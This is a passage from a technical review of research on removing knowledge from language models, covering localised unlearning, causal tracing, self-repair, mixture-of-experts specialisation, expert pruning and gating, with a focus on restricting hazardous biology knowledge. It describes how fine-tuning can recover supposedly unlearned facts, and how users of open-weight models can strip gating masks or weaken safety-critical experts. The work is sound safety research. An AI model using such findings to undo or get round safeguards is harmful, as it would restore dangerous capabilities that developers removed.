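These figures somewhat overstate the case, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact without replacing it, which is closer to what a developer needs for restriction. Across all these combinations of method and goal, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

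They suggest this happens because every layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing finds where information passes through the network, which need not be the best place to change it. The evidence comes from short English prompts and two fairly small models. It also doesn't directly contradict the five-head results, since Bair and colleagues located heads by removing them and measuring the damage. But it does undermine the inference that if the model uses a part, removing the knowledge means changing that part.

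### Unlearning when the right place is known

Localised unlearning restricts weight updates to the part of a network that seems to hold the unwanted knowledge. If it works badly, researchers may have picked the wrong part, or restricting updates to the right part may not help. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these explanations apart.

Lee and colleagues tried to make models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They used three published localisation methods, each of which chose 10% of a model's "value vectors". A value vector is what one feed-forward neuron adds to the model's running vector when it is active. They compared these choices with a random 10%, using a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model forgot one set of answers while keeping the rest. The random choice scored higher than all three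 methods on both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B. On Llama it scored 0.529, and the methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. On OLMo2 it scored 0.582, and the best method scored 0.542.

Next they controlled where the knowledge was stored, so that no search was needed. They trained a model on the authors it should keep, then taught it the authors to be unlearned while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. They compared unlearning that targeted exactly those vectors with unlearning that targeted a different 10%. Across two models and four unlearning methods, including RMU, targeting the right vectors did not significantly improve unlearning (all p > 0.3).

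Lee and colleagues conclude that a model can unlearn through many different sets of weights. When they updated the wrong vectors, the vectors that stored the unwanted answers did not change, yet the model still gave the desired answers. The updates must therefore have counteracted the stored knowledge without removing it, which is worrying for restriction. The main comparison measures only forgetting and retention, so it does not show whether further training would bring the unwanted answers back.

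In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) examined that question by planting invented people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers in known weights of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters. Each group of people had its own random 5% of the eligible weights; with 1% or 2%, the models could not memorise the details reliably. The researchers then ran unlearning methods and checked whether the weights holding the details had changed more than the others. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect precision.

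AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both choose a location before changing anything, scored 0.500 to 0.501. SimNPO, which does not try to localise, scored 0.512 to 0.516. An "oracle" method, given the correct weights in advance as a reference, scored about 0.91. Even so, the smaller model's answers about email addresses suggested that SimNPO had made it forget them nearly as well as the oracle had.

Boglioni and colleagues tested what remained by fine-tuning the unlearned models on details of *other* people, then asking 200 times about each person the models were supposed to have forgotten. For email addresses, the oracle leaked least, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, but it lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, compared with at most 1.5 for the oracle. MemFlex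 leaked no phone numbers on the larger model.

These results suggest that location affects how easily a model's old answers return more than it affects what the model answers right after unlearning. They don't prove it, because the oracle also used a different unlearning objective from its competitors, and the comparison didn't test that objective on the wrong weights. Lee and colleagues had that control, but their main comparison didn't include an attack to recover the old answers. An experiment with both the control and the attack would settle much of the disagreement.

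Tests on hazardous knowledge also provide evidence for localisation. *CLUE* (2025) reports that on WMDP, methods that locate first preserved other abilities much better than methods that fine-tune without localising, and attributes this to more precise targeting. Lee and colleagues' random baseline suggests a simpler explanation, that changing fewer weights does less damage, whichever weights they are. In their tests, WAGLE, a localising method also included in the *CLUE* comparison, had no clear advantage over a random choice of equal size. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a middle position, treating evidence about location as one input to choosing which weights to change, and says that this choice may need to be revised later.

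### Self-repair

Ablation also has a problem, because later parts of the network can compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced a layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. When they ablated middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost score.

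This happened without any further training. A later attention layer contributed more than usual, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them, caused this effect, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout.

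Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when ablating single heads, on general text and in several model families. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between heads and even between tokens for the same head, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject describing self-repair with a single percentage.

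Part of the repair happens because a transformer divides the running vector by a measure of its size before producing its output. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. By a rough estimate, this made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too.

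Rushing and Nanda also consider a more speculative explanation, in which several heads can do the same job and the later ones do it only if the earlier ones haven't. Some "backup" heads fit this explanation, though other kinds of heads seem to have no replacement.

A one-time ablation measures the loss that remains after the model compensates. The large drops that Bair and colleagues measured are real losses, since any self-repair had already happened when the model answered. Small drops are harder to interpret, because a backup head may have taken over the function of an important head that was removed.

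Neither study fine-tuned an ablated model, so the 70% figure does not measure relearning. Fine-tuning could still plausibly restore the capability quickly where a backup head already does part of the job, because it could strengthen that head. Arithmetic repair does not offer this advantage, because it only enlarges what other parts were already contributing.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

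Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide for edits, but they attribute this to the kind of localisation it performs, not to localisation in general. In their account, when a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, early feed-forward layers add the sport to the vector for the athlete's name, a step they call *fact lookup*. Later heads and feed-forward layers extract the sport and turn it into an answer. A method that ranks components by their effect on the output tends to select the extraction components, so an edit there may leave the sport in the running vector, where another prompt can still reach it.

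They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from the model's internal state after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. They then fine-tuned only the components that each localisation method selected, and compared this with fine-tuning the whole model.

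The aim of one experiment was to make a model forget the sport of every basketball player in the dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent, which should be low in the first two columns of results and high in the last.

| Components updated | Forgotten facts, original prompt | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
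| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing. Editing the components it selected stopped the model from ever naming the right sport in response to the original prompt, but the model picked basketball in about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. The reverse probably happened with head L0H14, whose removal seems to have broken the model's handling of the multiple-choice format and left the knowledge intact.

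For the relearning test, which used a smaller set of facts, Guo and colleagues replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones, fine-tuned the edited model on the true sports of half of them, and tested it on the other half. The model recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when the edits were localised by causal tracing, but only about 20% when they were localised by fact lookup. Probe results were similar. The early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by output effects, whereas lookup edits left the least trace of it.

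Where an edit goes can clearly matter, but it is less certain that lookup editing beats editing without any localisation. An appendix describes several baselines as "competitive" on relearning, including updating the whole model and updating random components. In the table, the results for fact lookup are also much closer to those for the whole model than to those for causal tracing. The safest conclusion is that choosing components by their effect on the output can be worse than editing without localisation.

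In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified hundreds of weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attack.

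A model's knowledge of which athletes play basketball is easier to locate and remove than its knowledge of virology. An athlete's sport is one word from a list of three, which is why a probe could find where it enters the network. Guo and colleagues needed a different and more laborious analysis for more varied facts, and their experiments don't show that an entire scientific subject has a comparable set of lookup layers.

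### Telling a broken path from missing knowledge

Editing the extraction stage breaks one path to a fact, while editing the lookup stage may remove the fact itself. The two edits can produce identical scores on the prompt the developer used for training. Asking for the fact in another format is the easiest way to distinguish them, as the basketball results show. Probing the model's internal states is a more direct check.

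Fine-tuning can show whether a model has kept supposedly removed knowledge only if the developer chooses the training data carefully. A model that recovers virology after training on virology may have learned it again. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by training on half of the forgotten facts about which sport each athlete plays and testing on the other half. One athlete's sport cannot be inferred from another's, so if the model recovers the facts it was not retrained on, it must have kept them. Boglioni and colleagues use the same logic when they train on some people's details and test on others'.

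The test fails when the facts are related. When Guo and colleagues changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining on half of the players completely restored the original answers for the other half, whichever components they had edited. The model only had to relearn that the answer was basketball. Facts in virology also support one another, so retraining on half of them and testing on the rest would still require a data-filtered model for comparison.

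## What the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models specialise in

Knowledge of a subject such as biology is more likely to be stored in experts than in attention heads, because experts are part of the feed-forward layers, where Guo and colleagues found that models look up facts. If ordinary training concentrated biology in a few experts, deleting them might remove the subject. But nobody assigns subjects to experts, and researchers disagree about how training divides the work among them.

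### How to tell what an expert does

The simplest way to measure an expert's specialisation is to count routing decisions. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, measure specialisation in a subject as the share of that subject's tokens for which the router selects the expert. They mainly studied DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts in each layer and uses six of them for each token. With even routing, each expert would process 6/64 of the tokens, or about 9.4%, so an expert that processes 30% of the tokens in French text would count as specialised in French.

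An expert can have a high count without being specialised, because it may process 30% of all tokens. It may also contribute very little when the router selects it. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) deals with this by multiplying the router's weight by the size of the expert's output, which measures how far the expert moves the token's running vector.

An expert that seems to specialise in biology may instead respond to particular words that biology text contains more often. To help separate the effects of word and subject, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, placed "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming one. The router in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b chose largely the same experts both times in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. An expert's apparent specialism can therefore depend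 on its layer, with early experts responding to the word and later ones to its context.

### Load balancing

A router can settle into sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others idle. Many developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick analyse a simplified version:

penalty = Σₑ (p̄ₑ − 1/E)²

Here E is the number of experts and p̄ₑ is the probability that the router gives expert e, averaged over a batch of training text.

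Whether this prevents specialisation depends on the batch. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the batch contains equal amounts of biology, law, code and French. If each expert takes one subject, every p̄ₑ is 0.25 and the penalty is zero. If the batch contains only biology, the same arrangement sends everything to one expert, and the penalty is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, the highest possible value. Training then pushes the router to spread biology over all four experts.

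Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point to a 2025 experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which the load-balancing penalty, when applied to small batches, seems to have made the model use the same experts for different topics. Wang and colleagues treat each token's internal state as the sum of a part shared by the whole batch and a part specific to that token, and prove that the penalty makes the router ignore the shared part. In a small batch, the shared part may well include the topic. A developer looking for biology experts should therefore check how the model's training balanced its experts.

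### Early findings

The first reports on open models conflicted. Mixtral (2024), with eight experts per layer, showed little specialisation by subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect this is because its developers built it from an existing model that had no experts. OpenMoE (2024) appeared to have experts that specialised in particular tokens whatever the context. The "apple" result contradicts this, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute the OpenMoE finding to insufficient training. OLMoE (2024) has 64 experts per layer, and its developers reported that text from different domains activated markedly different experts.

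DeepSeekMoE (2024) tried to sharpen specialisation through the architecture. It divided the experts into smaller ones and added two *shared experts* that process every token. The shared experts could then hold the knowledge that all subjects need, leaving the routed experts free to specialise.

This worked only in part, according to Chaudhari and colleagues. Most of DeepSeekMoE's routed experts showed little preference for a domain, and few processed far more than 9.4% of any domain's tokens. Using only the top-weighted expert for each token, instead of six, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by just 5%. They also report that the layer's output with one expert closely resembled its output with six, but some resemblance is guaranteed because both outputs include the token's running vector from before the experts acted.

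The top-weighted expert changes from token to token, so these results don't mean that one expert handles a whole subject. The perplexity result is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove biology knowledge by deleting experts. If a token's second to sixth choices of expert add so little, deleting many experts could cause no noticeable loss of knowledge in any subject, including biology.

### The experts that every subject uses

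The few heavily used experts may not be specialists either. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and compared three models' top experts in each. The lists of top experts for two domains overlapped by about 87% on average. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the router's total weight, whatever the domain. This happened even in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts meant to handle the common work.

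The experts in the committee responded to words such as "which", "suppose" and "the". The router spread technical terms over many experts instead, depending on context.

By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question, which probably exaggerates the overlap. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever their subject, so routing at that token may depend more on the format than on whether the question is about biology or law.

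They also blocked the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The model's share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% when the committee was blocked in any one of the three layers they highlight, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. They did not block random experts for comparison, but the result resembles the effect of removing the universal head L1H29 from Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who deleted the experts most active on biology questions could break the model and mistake the damage for successful removal of biology knowledge.

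### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a more basic reason to doubt that experts match human subjects. If P is the router's matrix and h is a token's internal state, the experts' scores are Ph. For two tokens with states h and h′,

‖Ph − Ph′‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h − h′‖

so tokens with similar states must get similar scores. They prove a tighter version that counts only the directions in which real internal states vary most.

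States that differ greatly can still be routed the same way. Suppose a router scores two experts using only the first two numbers of a three-number state. The states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) then get the same scores. The router in OLMoE reduces 2,048 numbers to 64 scores, so it has to ignore many differences between states. In measurements on five models, similar states led to similar routing, but different states only sometimes led to different routing.

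Routing can still follow subjects to some extent. When the researchers compared 100 passages of web text with 100 of mathematics, states differed more between the two collections than within them, which would explain why different domains tend to use different experts. If biology text occupies its own region of a model's internal space, the router can send that text to separate experts. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the router will do so, or that the region's boundary will match the one a developer would draw around hazardous biology.

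At a finer level, the patterns became hard to interpret. The researchers took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems written by 60 models, passed them through three MoE models, and compared the sets of experts that handled 80% of the tokens. Two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60% of these experts, which was no higher than the overlap between two solutions to different problems by the same writer. This suggests that features of the writing can affect routing as much as the particular problem does. It doesn't rule out a broad difference in routing between mathematics and biology, because all the texts were mathematics.

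In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model was reading them, but the patterns diverged once the model began to write its answer. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the model's prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it substantially on text that included answers. Anyone choosing biology experts to delete by looking only at questions could therefore miss the experts that matter for the answers.

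The researchers conclude that routing is unlikely to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it. Their conclusion supports changing the training, as was done for the EMO models described later.

### The case for domain experts

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, conclude that such experts do exist. They identified the tokens in a subject's questions that most affect the model's predictions, then ranked experts by how often each is active on the subject and how strongly it favours these tokens over common ones. To test the ranking, they increased the router's weight on the top experts and measured whether the model improved.

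In all ten models the researchers tested, tripling the weight on one expert improved performance on mathematics questions by between 3% and 45%. Using about 1% of the experts, they raised GPT-OSS-120B's biology score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 72.8% to 88.1%. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary training produces experts that help with a particular subject.

Most of the gain was evidently achievable without finding biology experts, so its size is less informative than it looks. A rival method that amplifies experts associated with reasoning raised the same score to 85.8%, and light fine-tuning raised it to 86.8%. On Qwen3-30B-Instruct, amplifying the biology experts added only one point. The comparisons do not include amplifying randomly chosen experts.

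The effect also varied inconsistently with the number of experts amplified. GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.4% in biology before any change. Amplifying its top 5 or 10 biology experts lowered the score to about 73%, amplifying 20 raised it to 78.7%, and amplifying 50 lowered it to 74.1%. If these experts cleanly specialised in biology, the score should not rise and fall in this way. Do and colleagues also never deleted the experts they found, so their results do not show how much biology a model would retain without them.

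Hu, Li and colleagues (*What Gets Activated*, 2026) come closer to a deletion test because they also weakened some experts. They looked for experts that the router chose often and with high confidence in one of three areas: recognising emotions in dialogue, school mathematics and MMLU. Most active experts were generalists. Even so, reducing the router's scores for the emotion experts lowered accuracy on emotion recognition from 51.4% to 43.1% in Mixtral and from 60.8% to 55.6% in DeepSeekMoE.

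In DeepSeekMoE, accuracy fell further, to 51.5%, when the experts turned down were instead those with the greatest effect on the model's output. So the experts that specialise in a task are not always the ones that matter most for it. A developer would also need much narrower areas than these, since MMLU alone includes biology, law and dozens of other subjects.

Experts specialise more clearly by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares routing for Hebrew and English. In a Nemotron base model, 18 of 128 experts favoured Hebrew, 16 favoured English and 94 showed no clear preference. In a Qwen base model, 56% of experts favoured one of the two languages. These counts average each expert number over all layers, but experts with the same number in different layers have no particular connection, so the counts may understate specialisation within layers. Hebrew and English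 also use different alphabets, which makes them much easier to separate than virology and immunology.

### Jobs narrower than a subject

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in small tasks rather than subjects. They had another language model describe each expert's role based on the passages where that expert had the largest effect, then tested whether the description could predict which new passages would activate the expert. The descriptions predicted activation well for most of the hundreds of experts they labelled.

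Some of the roles are very specific. In OLMoE, one expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes the rules of role-playing games. In Qwen3, one expert responds to text about the administrative geography of Iran. A few experts cover broader subjects, including one that handles patents and legal documents.

The researchers also wrote new sentences to test 30 of OLMoE's labelled experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that most promoted the expected word. The router skipped the expert 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

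To support their argument, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 categories and found that experts in late layers looked much more specialised with 5,000 than with 10. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because splitting a category into smaller ones can reveal differences but not hide them, so the labelled examples are more convincing evidence.

The closest of these examples to a biology expert is an OLMoE expert that handles chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine" and "-ase". It activates on the "amine" in "glutamine", for example, and promotes word fragments that help the model build rare chemical terms. Deleting it to remove biology knowledge might make the model worse at spelling the names of compounds, in harmless chemistry as well as hazardous biology, without removing what the model knows about them. Herbst and colleagues warn against trusting short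 labels too much and recommend checking them by ablation.

### Subjects spread across experts

The expert may simply be the wrong unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, a study from November 2026, looked at the individual neurons inside experts. They scored a neuron's importance for a domain as

importance = √( Σₜ [p(t) · a(t)]² ) · ‖w‖

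where p(t) is the router's weight on the neuron's expert for token t, a(t) is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the size of the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output when its activation is one. If a neuron has activations of 3 and 4 on two tokens, its expert has a weight of 0.5 both times, and ‖w‖ is 2, its importance is √(1.5² + 2²) × 2 = 5.

They applied this to six models and nine collections of text, covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. They used most of the collections both as ordinary text and as multiple-choice questions. For each collection they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. The selections from two separate samples of one collection shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, while those from different collections shared 15% to 24%. Two random selections would share about 6%.

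These neurons were concentrated in certain experts but made up only part of each. An expert counted as *enriched* for a domain if it held a disproportionate share of the neurons selected for that domain alone. For a typical domain, between 13% and 23% of experts were enriched, and they held 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router also tended to send text from that domain to the enriched experts.

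Earlier researchers disagreed partly because routing favours some experts for medicine, yet the same experts also hold neurons for other subjects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts enriched for a domain handled on average 40% of its routing decisions, but also 14% of those for other domains. Deleting "the medicine experts" would leave most of the processing of medical text in place and disrupt some of the processing of other text.

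Shared vocabulary explains only part of the pattern. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every sample. Overlap between domains rose, for example from 24% to 48% in OLMoE, but at least 74% of the original gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained in every model. So the same common token activates different neurons in a medical text than in a program.

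The neurons selected also depended on the format of the text. Within one subject, the neurons selected with ordinary text and those selected with multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35% on average. A developer who uses a multiple-choice test such as WMDP to find the neurons that handle biology may therefore find neurons that handle the multiple-choice format instead, as probably happened with the attention head L0H14.

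During OLMoE's main training, the ranking of experts by importance barely changed from one saved version to the next, with a typical correlation of 0.99. The ranking of neurons changed more. Its typical correlation between successive versions was 0.94, and the correlation between the first and last versions was only 0.34. An expert's contents can therefore change a great deal while its importance looks stable, so developers should locate a subject in the finished model.

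### Removing neurons instead of experts

Zhou and colleagues also deleted the top 10% of neurons for each domain. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the deleted neurons selected on ordinary text.

| Test | Original | Random 10% removed | Domain's top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.2 | 84.1 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 69.2 | 62.8 | 36.0 |
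| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 83.8 | 81.0 | 30.3 |

The model clearly needs these neurons, but PubMedQA is a weak test of medical knowledge because always answering "yes" scores 55.2%. One model's score rose from 14.6% to 35.4% after the deletion because it switched from answering "maybe" to "no".

The researchers tested each altered model only on tasks from the domain whose top neurons they had deleted. At the 6.25% selection level, 60% to 72% of a domain's top neurons are also top neurons for at least one other domain, and these shared neurons were deleted too. A model that scores zero on programming may therefore have lost the ability to program or the ability to write coherent text. Without scores on other subjects, the experiment shows that the deleted neurons are necessary for the domain, but not that deleting them leaves other abilities intact.

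In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues tried instead to shrink models while keeping all their abilities. They removed the neurons that mattered least across eleven domains and compared the results with REAP, a method that removes whole experts. With a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash's neurons or experts removed, the better version of neuron removal averaged 71.9% over eleven tests, compared with 69.0% for REAP and 74.7% for the original model. REAP preserved programming ability about as well as neuron removal did but lost more of the model's general knowledge, scoring 61.6% on MMLU compared with 69.4% for neuron removal.

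Removing half of Qwen3-30B-A3B reversed the result, with REAP averaging 60.8% and the two versions of the neuron method averaging 52.7% and 40.2%. Neurons are therefore not always the better unit for pruning, even though they describe specialisation more precisely.

The outcome also depended heavily on the text used to measure importance. When the researchers halved Qwen3 with the better version of their method, it scored 4% on MBPP, a programming test, using all eleven domains and 66.8% using only five collections of ordinary text. A developer's ranking of neurons or experts for deletion would also depend on the choice of sample texts.

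## Pruning, gating and unlearning individual experts

The most direct way to use an expert's apparent specialism is to delete the expert, but the router then sends its tokens to other experts. If the router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token and keeps the top two, a softmax over those scores gives experts 1 and 2 weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Deleting expert 1 gives experts 2 and 3 the same weights, because their scores also differ by 1.

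When experts are removed, the remaining ones often substitute for them well enough. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted eight of the 256 original experts in each layer of a version of Intern-S2, an open MoE model. The model's WMDP-Bio score averaged 78.9% over five random selections of experts, compared with 79.4% before deletion, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point. The model also contained added experts trained on biology, which were not deleted, so this test may understate how much the original experts matter.

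### Pruning for size

Most experiments that delete experts aim to save memory, not to restrict a model. Experts hold most of an MoE model's weights, so engineers look for the ones it can do without. To find them, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, give each expert i the score

Sᵢ = average of gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ over the tokens that the router sends to expert i

and delete the experts with the lowest scores. An expert with an output of size 4 on two tokens, and weights of 0.5 and 0.25, scores (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Because the average leaves out tokens that go elsewhere, an expert that the router rarely chooses can still score highly. Lasby and colleagues wanted to protect rare specialists in this way. A developer trying to remove hazardous biology would want to find those specialists and delete them.

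Deleting half of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using scores computed from programming examples, lowered the model's average on programming tests only from 55.8% to 54.1%, but lowered its average on multiple-choice tests from 72.1% to 50.3%. This is a good result for someone who wants a smaller programming assistant. However, the averages don't show which knowledge the model lost when its multiple-choice average fell by about 22 points.

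The text used to compute the scores matters a great deal. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead, the pruned models did slightly better on multiple-choice tests, but their programming accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. Pruning seems to have accidentally restricted the models by deleting experts that matter little for general text and a lot for programming. However, several of the models had stopped producing coherent output, which multiple-choice tests don't require, so the experiment can't separate a loss of programming knowledge from a loss of the ability to write.

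Pruning researchers judge their methods by how well the smaller model keeps its abilities, which provides very little evidence that a particular capability has been removed. A developer who wants to restrict a model needs to show that the chosen capability has fallen to the level of a model trained on filtered data, and that it stays there.

### Experts that work together

Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, argue that REAP misses something by scoring experts one at a time. Suppose experts A and B make contributions of size 3 and 4. If the router uses both for the same token, their estimate of the damage from deleting both is (3 + 4)² = 49. If it uses them for different tokens, the estimate is only 3² + 4² = 25. Their method, HOPE, records these joint contributions in a table F with one row and one column per expert,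 and looks for the set of deletions that minimises

pᵀFp

where p is a list with a 1 for each deleted expert and a 0 for each expert that stays. Without the entries for pairs, HOPE chooses the same experts as REAP.

The entries for pairs were on average a third as large as those for single experts, so cooperation between experts was substantial. Across 54 comparisons of five pruning methods, HOPE had the best average rank, 2.07. Its advantage was clearest when it deleted 40% to 50% of the experts. At those levels it beat REAP by up to 6.1 points on long programming tasks. Cooperation complicates restriction, because deleting an expert that contributes to biology also disturbs the experts that work alongside it, and those may be needed for other subjects.

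HOPE's choice of experts was stable when Tseng and colleagues repeated the measurement on new samples from the same collection of text. But of all the experts it chose for two different collections of programming text, only 60% were chosen for both. A developer could therefore delete rather different "biology experts" depending on which biology texts they used.

The detailed scores also show how easily pruning results can mislead. After HOPE deleted half of the experts in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model's GSM8K score rose slightly, from 92.2% to 94.2%, while its MMLU score fell from 65.2% to 29.8%, close to chance. Its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 0.35% to 10.2%. Deleting experts can't have taught the model new facts, so some of these scores probably depend on how it formats its answers, and the MMLU drop alone is weak evidence that it lost nearly all its academic knowledge.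 The testing procedure also seems to matter, since Jin and colleagues measured the same unpruned model at 82.4% on MMLU, not 65.2%.

*Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) comes closer to testing removal. Its method, EASY-EP, uses a few examples from a domain to find the experts that contribute most to it, so that a developer can keep those and delete the rest. In one analysis, the researchers instead deleted experts that ranked among the top 128 for one domain but for no other. Performance fell more in that domain than elsewhere, which is some evidence that ordinary training puts part of a domain's ability in separable experts.

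The effect was milder than when the researchers chose experts by router weights alone. EASY-EP's lists for different domains overlapped more, which left fewer experts that belonged to a single domain. The researchers suspect this explains the smaller loss. If so, a developer must choose between removing the experts that contribute most to biology, many of which also contribute to other subjects, and removing experts that matter less elsewhere but also contribute less to biology.

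### Switching experts at run time

Gating changes the router's scores while the model is running and leaves every expert in place. Setting an expert's score to minus infinity prevents the router from selecting it, while raising the score makes the router favour it. In the four-expert example, raising expert 4's score from −1 to 3 would give it a weight of 0.73 and push expert 2 out. Do and colleagues amplified their domain experts in a similar way, which added no computation at run time. Jin and colleagues found that masking their added experts and physically deleting them gave results within one standard error of each other.

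To decide which experts to gate, researchers usually compare expert activity in two situations. *Unveiling and Consulting Core Experts in Retrieval-Augmented MoE-based LLMs* (2024) counts how often the router uses each expert in two contrasting scenarios and sets aside those used often in both. According to *THESIS-MoE* (2026), *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)activation* (Fayyaz et al., 2025) compares expert activity under opposite behaviours, then activates or deactivates the experts it identifies.

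A model asked about a supplied document may answer from what it learned in training, even if the document contradicts this. Boosting experts associated with using the document, or masking those associated with ignoring it, can make the model rely on the document more. This is useful, but the model still contains what it learned in training. Similarly, a mask that stops a model from answering virology questions could leave its virology knowledge intact.

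*THESIS-MoE* tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A routing-based comparison method removed only part of the behaviour and damaged abilities the model should have kept. The paper cites earlier evidence that routing in models trained to be helpful and safe follows topic more than behaviour. If that holds generally, a topic such as virology may be a better target for gating than a behaviour such as sycophancy.

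Gating also has a limited reach. Masking the router's choices doesn't affect shared experts, which bypass the router's selection (*MASCing*, 2026), and it doesn't remove anything from the attention layers. Research on "safety-critical" experts cited in *RARE* (2026) suggests that safety behaviour can itself depend on a few experts, so gating can also weaken safeguards.

Gating makes the capability very easy to restore in a hosted model, but this is a weakness in an open-weight model because any user who controls the software can remove the mask.

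### Why unlearning can shift the router

A developer can also try to unlearn the knowledge inside experts instead of deleting or masking them, but rerouting causes problems here too. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied gradient ascent to Qwen1.5-MoE, training it to get worse at predicting the forget set. The model's WMDP score fell from 41.9% to 29.5%, but its MMLU score fell from 59.8% to 33.9%. Updating only the routers or only the experts did no better.

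They traced the damage to changes in routing. At first, between six and nine of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite processed most of the tokens in the WMDP forget set. As unlearning progressed, the router chose these experts less and less. Training can satisfy the unlearning objective by changing the experts that hold the hazardous knowledge, but it can also do so by routing the tokens to other experts. Then the original experts may keep the knowledge while training damages experts that never held it, which lowers performance on unrelated subjects.

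Freezing the router doesn't solve this, because if unlearning alters an earlier layer, the router receives a different vector and its choices still change.

SEUF tries to keep the router and the updates fixed on the same place. It averages each expert's router weight over a sample of the forget set and selects the expert with the highest average in the whole model. Only that expert and its router then change, which amounts to about 0.06% of the model's weights. An extra penalty, the anchor loss, discourages the router from abandoning the chosen expert:

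‖g − a‖²

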